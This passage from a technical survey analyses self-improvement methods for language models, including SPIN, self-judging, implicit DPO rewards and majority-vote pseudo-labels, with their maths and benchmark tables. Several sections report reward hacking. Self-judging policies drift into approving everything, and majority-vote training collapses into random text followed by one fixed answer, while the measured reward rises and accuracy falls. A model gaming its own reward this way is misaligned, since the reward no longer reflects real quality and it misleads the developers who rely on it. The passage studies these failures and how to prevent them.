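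$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Training raises the probability of responses that the policy writes less often than they appear in the data, and lowers the probability of those it writes more often. If the policy already matches the data, the fraction is 1 everywhere and the policy stays the same. Its responses then can't be told apart from those in the dataset better than by chance, and no change to the policy can bring the average loss below log 2. Training therefore moves the policy toward the dataset but can't improve it beyond that.

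Although the process stops changing the policy once it matches the data distribution, it isn't guaranteed to reach that point. Under the formula, each round multiplies the error for any two responses, measured as the difference in their $\log(p_{\text{data}}/\pi)$, by $1 - 1/\beta$, so the error shrinks only if $\beta$ is greater than 0.5. Chen and colleagues used 0.1 in the first three rounds, which gives a factor of −9, and 5 in the fourth, which gives 0.8. With $\beta$ at 0.1, if the ratio of two responses in the data was 60 to 40 and the policy gave them equal probability, the new policy's ratio would be 98 to 2. The early rounds presumably avoided overshooting because training was short and stopped well before the optimum.

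### SPIN's gains and the stall

Chen and colleagues used Zephyr-7B-SFT, a version of Mistral-7B fine-tuned on the UltraChat200k dataset, and 50,000 prompts from that dataset. From the second round on, they also kept the previous round's pairs. The first column gives the average over six benchmarks, three of which appear separately.

| Training of Zephyr-7B-SFT | Average (%) | GSM8K (%) | TruthfulQA (%) | MMLU (%) |
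|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1 | 26.8 | 43.7 | 60.9 |
| One more epoch of SFT | 57.2 | 25.9 | 44.4 | 57.9 |
| SPIN, round 1 | 60.8 | 35.1 | 49.2 | 60.0 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 62.1 | 35.8 | 55.2 | 59.3 |
| SPIN, round 3 | 63.0 | 38.1 | 54.9 | 59.9 |
| SPIN, round 4 | 63.2 | 39.0 | 54.9 | 60.0 |
| DPO on 62,000 pairs judged by GPT-4 | 61.3 | 33.4 | 55.2 | 58.5 |

More SFT on the same dataset made the model slightly worse, while SPIN improved it by 5.0 points. Unlike SFT, SPIN trains on pairs that contrast the model's own responses with the dataset's. For example, when asked how people in Southampton commute, the SFT model invented exact percentages, while the dataset's response said that it had no current data. After one round of SPIN, the model's answer no longer contained the percentages. The gains shrank from 2.7 points in the first round to 0.2 in the fourth.

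Chen and colleagues call the responses in their dataset human, but the dataset, UltraChat, consists of dialogues generated with OpenAI's models. Training with SPIN therefore made a 7-billion-parameter model write more like a stronger one, which is useful but closer to distillation than to self-improvement.

Yang, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Noise Preference Optimization*, found much less benefit from SPIN. In their runs on a Zephyr-7B model, the average score was 58.7% before SPIN, 59.6% after the first round and 58.6% after the third. GSM8K accuracy fell from 31.8% to 27.6%. They used 20,000 prompts instead of 50,000 and calculated some scores differently, so this is not an exact replication. Still, their results make the large GSM8K gain look less reliable.

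They see two reasons for the stall. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rated about 30% of the policy's responses as at least as good as the dataset's, so many pairs trained the policy on the wrong preference. The policy's responses also hardly changed from one round to the next. Yang and colleagues attribute this to a large initial margin between chosen and rejected responses, which would leave little for training to correct. This explanation doesn't fit the loss as they write it, because the policy equals the reference at the start of a round. The margin is therefore zero for every pair, however improbable either response is.

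Their method, DNPO, changes both the labels and the loss. GPT-4o-mini scores the two responses, and the higher-scoring one becomes the chosen response, regardless of its origin. A small trainable module also adds noise to the reference model's token scores on the rejected response. The module is trained to narrow the margin between the two responses while the policy is trained to widen it, so that the policy keeps changing. With DNPO, the Zephyr average rose to 61.2% by the last round. On Llama-3.2-3B, DNPO reached 52.8%, compared with 51.7% for SPIN.

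SPIN's main attraction was that it needed no outside judge, but with relabelling every pair depends on one. The relabelled pairs also reflect that judge's preferences. One prompt asks for a review of a recently bought item of clothing. The response in the dataset explained that the assistant couldn't buy or review clothes, while the policy's response described a blouse it claimed to own. Yang and colleagues present the invented review as the better response. SPIN would have trained the policy away from that review, as it did with the invented Southampton percentages.

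### The reward implied by DPO

A policy trained with DPO can be used to score responses without a rubric, because DPO expresses the reward through probabilities. *SeRA* (Ko, Dingliwal and colleagues, 2024) chooses data using the difference between two such scores, called the implicit reward margin. This margin is $\Delta$, the gap inside the DPO loss.

SeRA starts from existing labelled preference pairs and drops those with a small margin, which are more likely to be ambiguous or mislabelled. The policy then writes new responses, and SeRA forms them into further pairs using the same margin, combined across policies from several rounds. The method works with models too small to follow a judging prompt, such as the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama.

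With Claude 3 as the judge, training on pairs selected by margin gave higher win rates than training on all the pairs or on pairs selected by GPT-4's scores. In a TinyLlama experiment, Ko and colleagues also found that the trained model's implicit rewards followed response length less closely than with the other selection methods. These results concern the selection of pairs that already had labels. A policy that also labels its own new responses is on less certain ground. If a further round fully optimised the implicit reward, with the latest policy as the new reference and the same $\beta$, the result would be

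$$\pi_{t+1} \propto \pi_t \cdot \frac{\pi_t}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}.$$

The log-probabilities would move again by the same amount in the same direction. This helps if the original labels were correct and training stopped too early, but it amplifies anything the policy learned by mistake just as much.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses an even simpler self-reward, the log-probability that the current policy assigns to the whole response. In the ideal case, each round raises every response's probability to the power $1 + 1/\beta$ and rescales. With $\beta = 1$, a 60–40 split between two responses becomes 69–31 and then 84–16. Probability shifts towards the responses that were already likely, as it would at a lower temperature. As with voting, this improves accuracy only where the most likely response tends to be right.

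### The gap between checking and producing

Self-judgement can teach a model something only if the model is better at recognising good responses than at writing them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this condition into a measurable quantity. Let $J(f)$ be the average quality of the responses from a model $f$, and $f[w(\hat u_g)]$ the distribution of those responses after filtering or reweighting by the scores $\hat u_g$ of a judge $g$. The generation-verification gap is

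$$\text{gap}(f, g) = J\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big) - J(f).$$

For self-improvement, $f$ and $g$ are the same model. The gap is measured before any retraining, so it measures the value of the judgement without side effects of training, such as learning the expected answer format.

With right/wrong answers, the gap depends on three numbers. If the solve rate is $p$ and the judge approves a share $a$ of correct responses and a share $b$ of wrong ones, then

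$$\text{gap} = \frac{p(1-p)(a-b)}{pa + (1-p)b}.$$

For $p = 0.5$, $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.4$, filtering raises accuracy from 50% to 66.7%, a gap of 16.7 points. The gap is zero when $a = b$, so filtering doesn't help if the judge approves everything or decides by coin toss.

A model that is already right 95% of the time can gain at most 5 points. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each prompt by the room left for improvement and averages over prompts. With the same judge and $p = 0.95$, the gap is 2.4 points, but the relative gap is 49%, compared with 33% at $p = 0.5$.

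They measured both on pre-trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, with 128 responses per prompt, each judged once. On GSM8K and MATH, the relative gap grew steadily with pre-training compute, provided that the judge reasoned before scoring. The growth seemed roughly proportional to the logarithm of compute. The absolute gap showed no such trend, because larger models make fewer mistakes to filter out and their mistakes are harder to detect. When a separate model judged the responses, the gap rose with the size of the judge and fell with the size of the model that wrote them.

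The gap was zero or negative with nearly every judging method for the smallest models and for Llama-2-7B. The table also shows results for trivia questions, where no Qwen2 model gained as much as one point, and for sudoku, where only the largest made a real gain.

| | Qwen2-1.5B | Qwen2-7B | Qwen2-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions, accuracy (%) | 13.9 | 29.1 | 41.5 |
| Trivia questions, gap (points) | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
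| 4 × 4 sudoku, accuracy (%) | 0.6 | 2.1 | 8.8 |
| 4 × 4 sudoku, gap (points) | 0.0 | −0.1 | 17.0 |

Checking a trivia answer takes the same knowledge as giving it, so a model gains little by checking its own answers. The sudoku result is more surprising, because checking a finished grid is much easier than filling it in. Song and colleagues suspect that models see plenty of checked maths in pre-training but few checked sudokus, and that only the largest models can work out how to check one. A model may therefore be unable to check its answers even on a task that is easy to check in principle.

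Repeating the loop shrinks the gap. On GSM8K, it fell almost to zero within two or three rounds for Qwen1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, and it lasted no longer in the larger models. Pass@k rose for small $k$ but fell for large $k$, so the models lost some correct solutions they had occasionally found before. ReST-EM, which used an answer key, had improved pass@k at every $k$ tested. Song and colleagues think the self-judging models rejected rare correct answers and so converged on wrong ones.

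Requiring several judging methods to agree gave a modest improvement. For Qwen2-72B, the gap was 2.1 to 2.5 points with a single method and 3.7 points with a filter that required all three to approve.

### A judge that learns to approve everything

The definition of the gap holds the judge fixed while the policy trains. If the two share weights, training can also change the judge, so the measured reward can rise even if the responses do not improve. Models already score their own responses leniently before this training. In experiments by Song and colleagues, the most common score was 10 out of 10.

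*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) uses online RL with GRPO on prompts that contain several requirements, such as a length limit or a forbidden word. Before training, DeepSeek-R1 turns each prompt into a checklist. During training, a judge answers yes or no for each item, and the reward depends on the share of items it approves. In the self-judging version, the policy is also the judge.

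Dash and colleagues trained Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere, and tested it on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts whose requirements a program can check. Without safeguards, the score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. They call this always-yes collapse, because the judge drifts towards approving every item whether or not the response satisfies it.

The product rule shows how it can happen. If $R_\theta$ is the reward from a judge with the policy's own weights, the gradient of the expected reward has two parts:

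$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R_\theta(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[R_\theta(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla R_\theta(x,y)\big].$$

The first part makes highly rated responses more probable, and the second raises the ratings of responses that the policy already writes. The second part is zero when the judge is separate or frozen. Dash and colleagues add that a model is likely to be overconfident about the kind of response it produces most readily, so the judge is least reliable on the responses it rates most often during training.

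Another of their experiments helps to separate the damage done by sharing weights from the effect of a weak judge. When the initial policy judged a separately trained copy of itself, the copy's IFEval score was 73.8% after 200 steps, practically unchanged. Under otherwise similar conditions, the score rose to 82.4% with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge and to 84.0% with the larger GPT-OSS-120B.

Self-Rewarding Language Models have some protection against this collapse because they work in rounds. The policy scores all the responses before each round of training begins, so becoming more lenient during the round cannot raise those scores. If it then gave every response the same high score in the next round, the ties would yield no preference pairs and the loop would run out of training data. This is roughly what happened when Yuan and colleagues left out the judging examples and the scores converged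 on 4.

Dash and colleagues propose three stabilisers for the shared model:

- **Repeated judgements.** The model judges each item several times, and the reward depends on the share of yes votes, which reduces noise.
- **Training as a judge.** The model also practises on checklist items with known labels and on its own recent responses. For the latter, it takes the label from its own votes, but only where they are clear enough. At least 75% yes counts as a pass and at most 37.5% as a failure.
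- **A penalty on yes votes.** It applies to responses that failed the checklist overall but still received some yes votes, and so directly opposes growing leniency.

The next table gives IFEval scores after 100 steps, for runs that all used labelled examples and the penalty.

| Stabilisers | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|
| Before training | 73.9 |
| Labelled examples, 3 votes, strong penalty | 74.8 |
| Labelled examples, 3 votes, weak penalty | 75.6 |
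| The model's own recent responses added, 3 votes | 76.3 |
| The model's own recent responses added, 8 votes | 77.0 |

The full set of stabilisers turned a large loss into a gain of 3.1 points. Neighbouring rows differ by less than one point, or about five prompts out of 541, so the ranking of the individual stabilisers is uncertain. The gain is also less than a third of the 11.1 points gained in a 500-step run with GPT-OSS-120B as an outside judge. The run without stabilisers took 400 steps to lose 19 points, so 100 steps are too few to tell whether the stabilisers prevent the collapse or only delay it. The stabilisers also bring back an external signal, because the labelled examples give the judge a standard that its own training can't change.

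## Replacing the answer key with a majority vote

In place of an answer key, developers can sample several solutions to a problem and use the most frequent final answer as the pseudo-label. The model then only has to reach the right answer more often than any single wrong one, whereas a model that judges its own responses has to recognise the good ones. Majority voting began as self-consistency, a method for getting better answers from a finished model. It works because wrong solutions tend to give different answers. If 30% of samples are right and the other 70% are split evenly among seven wrong answers, the right answer gets three times as many votes as any wrong one.

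*Semantic Voting* (2025) describes how researchers then moved the vote into training, first as a filter for SFT and later as a rule for forming preference pairs and as a reward for online RL. It also notes the main restriction, that a program must be able to match answers exactly. Exact matching works for arithmetic and multiple-choice questions but not for most of what people ask a chatbot.

### One or two rounds on voted answers

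In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) applied the vote to Google's PaLM-540B. They used the training questions from six datasets without the answers. The model wrote 32 solutions to each question at temperature 0.7, and every solution that ended in the majority answer went into the training set. They then ran a single round of SFT for each dataset.

| Dataset | One answer, before (%) | Vote, before (%) | One answer, after (%) | Vote, after (%) |
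|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 56.5 | 74.4 | 73.5 | 82.1 |
| DROP (reading with numbers) | 70.6 | 78.2 | 76.2 | 83.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 85.2 | 88.7 | 88.3 | 89.8 |
| OpenBookQA (common sense) | 86.4 | 90.0 | 93.0 | 94.4 |
| ANLI-A2 (inference) | 58.9 | 64.5 | 65.3 | 66.5 |
| ANLI-A3 (inference) | 60.6 | 63.4 | 67.3 | 67.9 |

After training, a single answer was about as accurate as a majority vote had been before, as one would expect if the model had simply learned to give its majority answer directly. On three datasets, a single answer was somewhat more accurate than the earlier vote. Accuracy also rose on six datasets not used in training.

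Wrong labels did limited harm because the filter gives them less weight. A question contributes training examples in proportion to the votes its majority answer received, so a question with 30 votes out of 32 counts almost four times as much as one with 8. Huang and colleagues found that larger majorities were more often right on GSM8K. The method still needed a few human-supplied worked examples in the prompt. When the model also wrote its own questions, starting from ten real ones, single-answer accuracy on GSM8K reached only 66.2%.

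Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, combined the vote with the right/wrong pairs of Pang and colleagues. Their method, ScPO, samples eight solutions per problem. A solution with the most common answer becomes the chosen response, and one with the least common answer becomes the rejected response. The loss is the DPO plus NLL loss from Pang's method, multiplied by a weight for each pair:

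$$w(x) = \frac{V(y_w) - V(y_l)}{k}$$

Here $V$ is the number of votes for a response's final answer and $k$ is the number of samples. If the chosen answer gets five of eight votes and the rejected answer gets one, the pair has a weight of 0.5, and if the two answers tie, the weight is zero.

Prasad and colleagues trained the base Llama-3-8B for two rounds and ran several alternatives on the same model. The table shows the accuracy of single answers after the second round.

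| Training of Llama-3-8B | Source of the labels | GSM8K (%) | MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 41.2 | 14.5 |
| DPO plus NLL | Reward model | 50.1 | 18.1 |
| SFT on majority solutions | Vote | 56.7 | 17.0 |
| ScPO | Vote | 63.9 | 19.7 |
| DPO plus NLL | Answer key | 64.3 | 20.3 |
| ScPO with labelled pairs added | Answer key and vote | 66.6 | 20.5 |

Training with the majority vote came within one point of training with the answer key on both datasets. On the newer Llama-3.1-8B, the vote was 1.3 points behind on GSM8K and slightly ahead on MATH, at 23.2% against 22.9%. Part of every gain in the table may come from learning the answer format, because the gains are measured from a pre-trained model prompted without worked examples. This doesn't affect the comparison between the vote and the key.

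Voting works on MATH even though the initial model is right only one time in seven. ScPO handles this low accuracy by dropping problems without a clear majority. Prasad and colleagues varied the share of votes the top answer needed and used the answer key to check the resulting pairs. The margin in the next table is the accuracy of the chosen responses minus the accuracy of the rejected ones.

| Required vote share | Margin (points) | Number of pairs | MATH accuracy after one round (%) |
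|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 | 6,700 | 15.4 |
| 30% | 44 | 2,400 | 16.3 |
| 50% | 57 | 1,800 | 17.4 |
| 70% | 68 | 700 | 14.8 |

A strict threshold gives cleaner pairs but too few of them. With a 50% threshold, only about 600 of the original MATH problems passed in the first round, compared with 2,700 when the pairs were formed using the answer key. Problems the model wrote itself made up for part of the shortfall. Any of these that are unanswerable do little damage, because the model's answers to them rarely agree and the threshold removes them.

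ScPO did use some true labels. Prasad and colleagues used about 800 held-out labelled problems from each dataset to set the threshold and pick the best checkpoint in each round. They also stopped training early. A third round added only 0.3 points on GSM8K and practically nothing on MATH, so these results are weak evidence about the effects of longer training.

### When the right answer is in the minority

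The risk becomes clear from a problem on which the model has a preferred mistake. Suppose that 45% of samples give the right answer and 55% give the same wrong one. The developers could weight each solution by the share of votes for its answer. If every round reached its optimum, the new shares would be proportional to the squares of the old ones:

$$p_{t+1} = \frac{p_t^2}{p_t^2 + (1-p_t)^2}$$

Researchers could also keep only the majority answer, as Huang and colleagues did, or use a verifier. The table shows the share of correct answers under each rule.

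| Selection rule | Start (%) | Round 1 (%) | Round 2 (%) | Round 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight by vote share | 45 | 40 | 31 | 17 |
| Keep the majority answer | 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep what a verifier passes | 45 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The row for the majority answer assumes a very large number of samples. In a vote of nine, the right answer would still win 38% of the time, and in a vote of 99 it would win 16% of the time. More samples therefore make the label less likely to be correct on this problem, but more likely to be correct on a problem where 55% of the samples are right. Whether voting helps overall depends on how many problems of each kind the training set contains.

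### Voting at every update

Majority voting can also supply the reward for online RL, with a new vote in every batch. Zuo and colleagues did this in 2025 with TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning), which gives a response a reward of 1 if its answer matches the current majority and 0 otherwise, and trains the policy with GRPO. The name refers to its main use, adapting a model to the unlabelled questions of a test.

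In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues used the same reward in long runs on ordinary training sets. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 16 problems per update and 32 samples per problem. For comparison, they ran the same algorithm with true answers. They tested every model on three maths competitions not in the training data.

On 12,000 problems from MATH and on 919 older competition problems, training on majority-vote answers matched the peak accuracy of training on true answers. Accuracy roughly doubled in both cases. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 competition problems, the two runs improved at about the same rate for the first 400 to 600 updates. The run with true answers then kept improving slowly, while accuracy in the majority-vote run collapsed. At its best, the majority-vote run had reached about 75% of the final performance with true answers.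 Accuracy also collapsed when majority-vote training on MATH continued for more than two passes.

The measured reward jumped just as accuracy fell, so the drop was not visible in the reward. The KL divergence from the initial model rose sharply at the same point. After the collapse, the model wrote an essentially random string of tokens, followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this is an optimal policy for the reward. If every sample gives the same answer, every sample agrees with the majority, whatever the question.

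Accuracy can also collapse in a run that takes its votes only once. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, sampled eight solutions to each of 1,024 problems, fixed the voted labels and made 1,024 updates on them, in effect one very long round. The measured reward reached its maximum, but accuracy on three tests fell to zero. Huang and colleagues had made 10,000 updates in their single round without such damage. One possible reason is that SFT can only imitate solutions the model wrote beforehand, whereas a policy gradient also makes other responses less likely and so can move the model towards text it never sampled.

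### The sharpening theorem

He et al. argue that the decline is inherent in any reward that comes from the policy itself. They say such a reward sharpens the initial distribution by making likely answers more likely, and they prove this for the majority vote.

Let $p$ be the probability that the policy gives the current majority answer to a problem. With the usual KL-regularised objective, an update that reached its optimum would change $p$ to

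$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

The odds in favour of the majority answer grow by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ with each update. In the example above, with $\beta = 1$, the wrong answer's probability would rise from 55% to 77%, then 90%, then 96%. Repeating the update drives $p$ to 1. The limit is the initial policy conditioned on the first majority answer. This has the same form as the target of rejection sampling, with the vote in place of the verifier.

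The theorem assumes that the majority answer never changes and that every update makes it more probable. The proof needs a stronger version of the second assumption, that each update covers at least a fixed fraction of the distance to its optimum. Otherwise $p$ could keep rising but level off below 1. To check the assumptions, He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of four MATH problems, with 1,024 samples per update. The leading answer never changed, and its share of the samples rose from 7–15% at the start to at least 98.5% after 50 updates.

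This explains why the policy becomes more certain, but it doesn't explain the collapse. If the majority answer to every problem stayed the same, accuracy on the training set would end up at the vote's initial accuracy. For most models that is well above the accuracy of single answers, so under the theorem, accuracy should rise and then plateau. A policy that gives the same answer to every problem must have changed its majority answer on most of them, which the first assumption rules out.

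Some positive results are also inconsistent with the majority answer staying fixed during training. He and colleagues applied TTRL to a small set of competition problems. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the untrained model's majority vote levelled off at 50.8% with 1,024 samples, while single answers after training reached 68.1%. For the 1.5B version, the figures were 37.3% and 48.9%. The model must have switched from a wrong majority answer to a right one on some problems.

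Both effects require training on one problem to change the answers to others. The timing in Shafayat's DAPO run also suggests that this happens. At 16 problems per update, 400 to 600 updates cover between 6,400 and 9,600 of the 17,398 problems, so the decline began before the model had been through the set once. Repeatedly sharpening the model's answers to the same problems therefore can't have caused it. The model more likely learned something that applied to all the problems, first a better way of solving them and later an easier way of making its answers agree.

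### Most rewards can be right when most labels are wrong

In the early phase, the rewards from a majority vote are more accurate than its labels. The label is wrong whenever the majority is wrong, but a reward is wrong only if it differs from the one an answer key would have given. Suppose 16 samples contain three with the same wrong answer, one with the right answer and 12 scattered across other wrong answers. The label is wrong, but 12 of the 16 rewards are correct, because the scattered wrong answers would also get zero with an answer key.

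For a whole dataset, let $L$ be the share of correct labels. On the remaining problems, let $m$ be the average share of samples that give the voted answer and $c$ the share that give the right one. Then

$$\text{reward accuracy} = L + (1-L)(1 - m - c).$$

With $L = 0.4$, $m = 0.10$ and $c = 0.03$, only 40% of labels are correct but 92% of rewards are. This protection disappears as training goes on. If the wrong majority answers grow to 60% of samples on the problems where they occur, reward accuracy falls to 62%, and with complete agreement it falls to 40%, the accuracy of the labels. The measured reward, which is the average vote share, rises to its maximum as reward accuracy falls, and this can happen without any label changing.

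He et al. observed this divergence when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO. At first, training with the majority vote matched or exceeded training with true answers on three tests. Later, the measured reward kept rising while reward accuracy and test accuracy both declined.

Reward accuracy also overstates the quality of the early signal, because some rewards have more influence than others. In the example with 16 samples, GRPO gives each of the three majority responses a weight of 2.08 and every other response −0.48. It therefore gives all of the positive weight to a wrong answer and pushes down the one right response along with the scattered errors. Only the pressure against those errors remains useful, and it may well carry over to other problems.

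### How long the runs last

He and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, the number of samples, the strength of the KL penalty and the number of updates per batch. Nearly every setting eventually led to decline. The table shows runs with the majority vote on DAPO.

| Model and setting | Result |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base, most stable settings | Collapse at about 1,000 steps |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base, 16 samples per problem | Collapse within 220 steps |
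| Qwen3-1.7B-Base, 32 samples per problem | Collapse within 180 steps |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base, one problem per update | Collapse within 20 steps |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Reward accuracy near zero by step 200 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Reward accuracy above 0.8 throughout |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Collapse by step 40 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT | Improves at first, collapses later |

The run with one problem per update collapsed so quickly because most of its votes came from an older policy. The model samples solutions to 64 problems at a time, then makes a separate update for each problem. A KL penalty of 0.005 delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps and made training noisier.

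The effect of the number of samples is less obvious, since a larger vote should give more reliable labels. He and colleagues attribute it to a stronger push towards the majority. The example with 45% right answers suggests a related reason. The right answer sometimes wins a small vote by chance, and the reward then favours it, but this almost never happens in a large vote.

### Confidence as the reward

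Voting requires several samples and answers that a program can compare. Other methods compute the model's confidence in a single response from its token probabilities and use that confidence as the reward. In the table, $U$ is the uniform distribution over the vocabulary, $H$ is entropy, $\pi_t$ is the policy's distribution for token $t$, and all averages are over the response's tokens.

| Reward | Formula | How training failed |
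|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | average of $\mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, \pi_t)$ | Slow decline |
| Token-level entropy | minus the average of $H(\pi_t)$ | Repetitive text |
| Trajectory-level entropy | average of $\log \pi_t(y_t)$ | Repetitive text |
| Probability | product of $\pi_t(y_t)$ | Very short answers |

He et al. tested all four on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and found that how each one fails depends on its formula. A product of probabilities shrinks with every token, so the policy learns to write short responses. At 0.9 per token, a 20-token response has a probability of 12%, and a 100-token response has a probability of 0.003%. An average can instead reward padding. If a 50-token response has an average log-probability of −0.3, adding 150 tokens of predictable repetition at −0.01 each raises the average to about −0.08.

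He and colleagues only sketch their argument that these rewards all sharpen the policy. They assume that a more probable response always gets a higher reward. This is false in the padding example, where the padded response is less probable as a whole ($e^{-16.5}$ against $e^{-15}$) but gets the higher reward. They also leave out self-certainty, which they say needs a separate analysis. The claim that every self-derived reward sharpens the initial distribution is therefore well supported for the vote but less so for confidence. The experiments do show a decline for nearly all of these rewards. Self-certainty was the most robust, though it brought the smallest gains.

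### Small training sets

He et al. found an exception when the training set was small. They drew subsets of 32 to 16,384 problems from DAPO and trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each for 600 updates. Performance remained stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more, the measured reward and true accuracy diverged as before. When they repeated the runs at 32, 128 and 512 problems with three random seeds, training never collapsed with 32 problems and always collapsed with 512.

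Training on the 40 problems of the AMC 2023 competition was stable too, and it improved accuracy on those problems and on a different competition. TTRL was designed for this setting, and the setting may explain why several papers on such rewards report success without mentioning collapse.

He and colleagues suggest that a model can memorise 32 answers with small, local changes to its weights, while a large set forces it to change its general behaviour. The KL divergence from the initial model was 0.057 after 600 updates on 32 problems and about twice that on 512. But a factor of two seems too small to explain such different outcomes.

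A simpler explanation, compatible with theirs, is that GRPO learns nothing from a problem once all its samples agree, because they then receive equal rewards. On 32 problems, the measured reward quickly approached 1, so training nearly stopped. On a large set, there are always more problems without agreement, and these keep pushing the policy towards consistency. If this is right, small sets are safe because the training signal runs out early, and adding new problems from time to time would remove that protection.

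### Wrong votes that still help

He et al. trained a model on only 32 problems, chosen because the base model's majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. Almost none of the labels were correct during training, and none were after 100 steps. The model's confidence in its wrong answers grew, yet, puzzlingly, its accuracy rose on two competitions outside the training set.

They also trained on single MATH problems, using trajectory-level entropy as the reward. On 22 of the 25 problems, the model became more certain, and its answer stayed right or stayed wrong. On two problems the answer went from wrong to right, and on one it went from right to wrong. In a further experiment they trained, one at a time, on six problems where the most confident response was mostly wrong, and tested the model on two others. Its answers to both test problems went from wrong to right.

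This shows that training can carry over from one problem to another, but the choice of test problems makes the result look more general than it is. The model had already gone from wrong to right answers on the same two problems when it trained on them directly. Greater certainty was therefore known to correct its answers to them, so it is not very surprising that certainty learned from other problems did too. Randomly chosen test problems would have been more informative.

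The answers here are wrong, so they can't explain the improvement. *No Free Lunch* (2025), which He and colleagues discuss, attributes the early gains from such rewards to learning the expected output format. That would fit, since wrong solutions can be just as good as right ones at teaching the model to finish its reasoning and mark a final answer. It fits less well with the models that overtook their own initial vote by 12 to 17 points, because a vote already discounts badly formatted samples to some extent. He and colleagues instead emphasise that the model's confidence may be misplaced on the training problems but justified on the test problems. A run with random labels, or with a reward for format alone, would help distinguish the two explanations.

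### Exploration and the choice of model

In these experiments, raising the temperature to encourage exploration and counter excessive certainty usually delayed collapse but did not remove its cause. With the majority vote, a temperature of 1.2 kept training stable for longer than 1.0 but lowered peak performance, while 0.6 and 0.8 led to early agreement on labels that were often wrong. The higher temperature delayed collapse considerably with the entropy and probability rewards, but it worsened results with the self-certainty reward because the policy never settled.

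Token entropy can also be very high when a model's answers no longer vary. Shafayat's collapsed model, for example, produced nearly random text before its fixed final answer. A bonus for token entropy would not have helped prevent this kind of collapse and might have encouraged it.

*No Free Lunch* attributes the later decline to the loss of uncertain linking words that support reasoning. He et al. object that entropy doesn't predict which models last, since the base models in their comparison started with higher entropy than the fine-tuned ones but collapsed sooner. They think a model's survival depends on how well its confidence matches correctness before training starts.

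This would explain the large differences between model families. Qwen models lasted longer than Llama models, and fine-tuning on worked solutions helped in both families. Smaller models outlasted larger ones of the same family, which He and colleagues attributed to larger models' greater capacity for fitting noisy rewards. The most stable model in the table was distilled from DeepSeek-R1, whose developers had trained it with an answer check, so its good calibration may partly come from that earlier external signal. He and colleagues also mention a concern that some models saw benchmark problems during pre-training. A remembered answer would tend to win the vote even if the model could not work it out. Shafayat's experiments used a Qwen model throughout, so their early success may not carry over to other families.

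He et al. use these differences to test how much a model stands to gain from RL with true answers. They count the updates until reward accuracy drops below 1% and find, across seven models, that those that collapse later gain more. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, the counts ranged from 14 to 195, and the test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training. Their definition of reward accuracy compares each reward with the answer key, although they present the test as needing no labels. Without labels, developers would have to infer the collapse from something else, such as a sudden rise in agreement.

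### Adding some true labels

Deciding when to stop training is the use that needs the fewest true labels. Shafayat and colleagues recommend a small labelled validation set, which lets developers keep the checkpoint from before accuracy declines, although early stopping can't raise the peak. A few hundred problems should be enough. With 300, the standard error of an accuracy near 40% is about 2.8 points, much smaller than the drop in a collapse.

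True labels can also go into the training data. One version of ScPO pairs right and wrong solutions to problems with known answers, gives these pairs a weight of 1, and uses the vote for all other problems. It scored 2.4 points higher on GSM8K than training with the answer key alone, so voted problems can help even when labels are available. But Prasad and colleagues used the full labelled training set and ran only two rounds, so their result doesn't show how few labels would keep a long run stable.

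A rough calculation gives an idea of what the number depends on. Suppose that a share $\lambda$ of the problems has true labels and that the policy can't tell which ones. A policy that is right with probability $a$ and agrees with its own majority with probability $c$ earns an average reward of $\lambda a + (1-\lambda)c$. A policy that gives one fixed answer to everything earns about $1-\lambda$, because it fails on the labelled problems. The fixed answer pays better as long as

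$$\lambda < \frac{1-c}{1-c+a}.$$

For a weak model with $a = 0.4$ and $c = 0.6$, half of the problems would need labels to remove the fixed answer's reward advantage. For a strong model with $a = 0.8$ and $c = 0.9$, 11% would be enough. The calculation compares only two end points. Training may never reach the fixed answer, in which case fewer labels would be enough, or the model may memorise the labelled problems and give the fixed answer to the rest.

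The labels also have to be introduced before the collapse. Once a policy gives the same wrong answer to every labelled problem, all its samples fail, so true labels give GRPO no gradient and the developers have to go back to an earlier checkpoint.

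## Retraining on the model's own output with no filter

Every loop described so far selects or ranks the samples, even if it uses only the model's own vote. Without this step, developers sample from the policy and run SFT on all the outputs, so any improvement must come from another part of the round.

### The expected gradient is zero

Suppose that the samples come from the current policy at temperature 1, with no token excluded. Averaged over these samples, the gradient that SFT follows is

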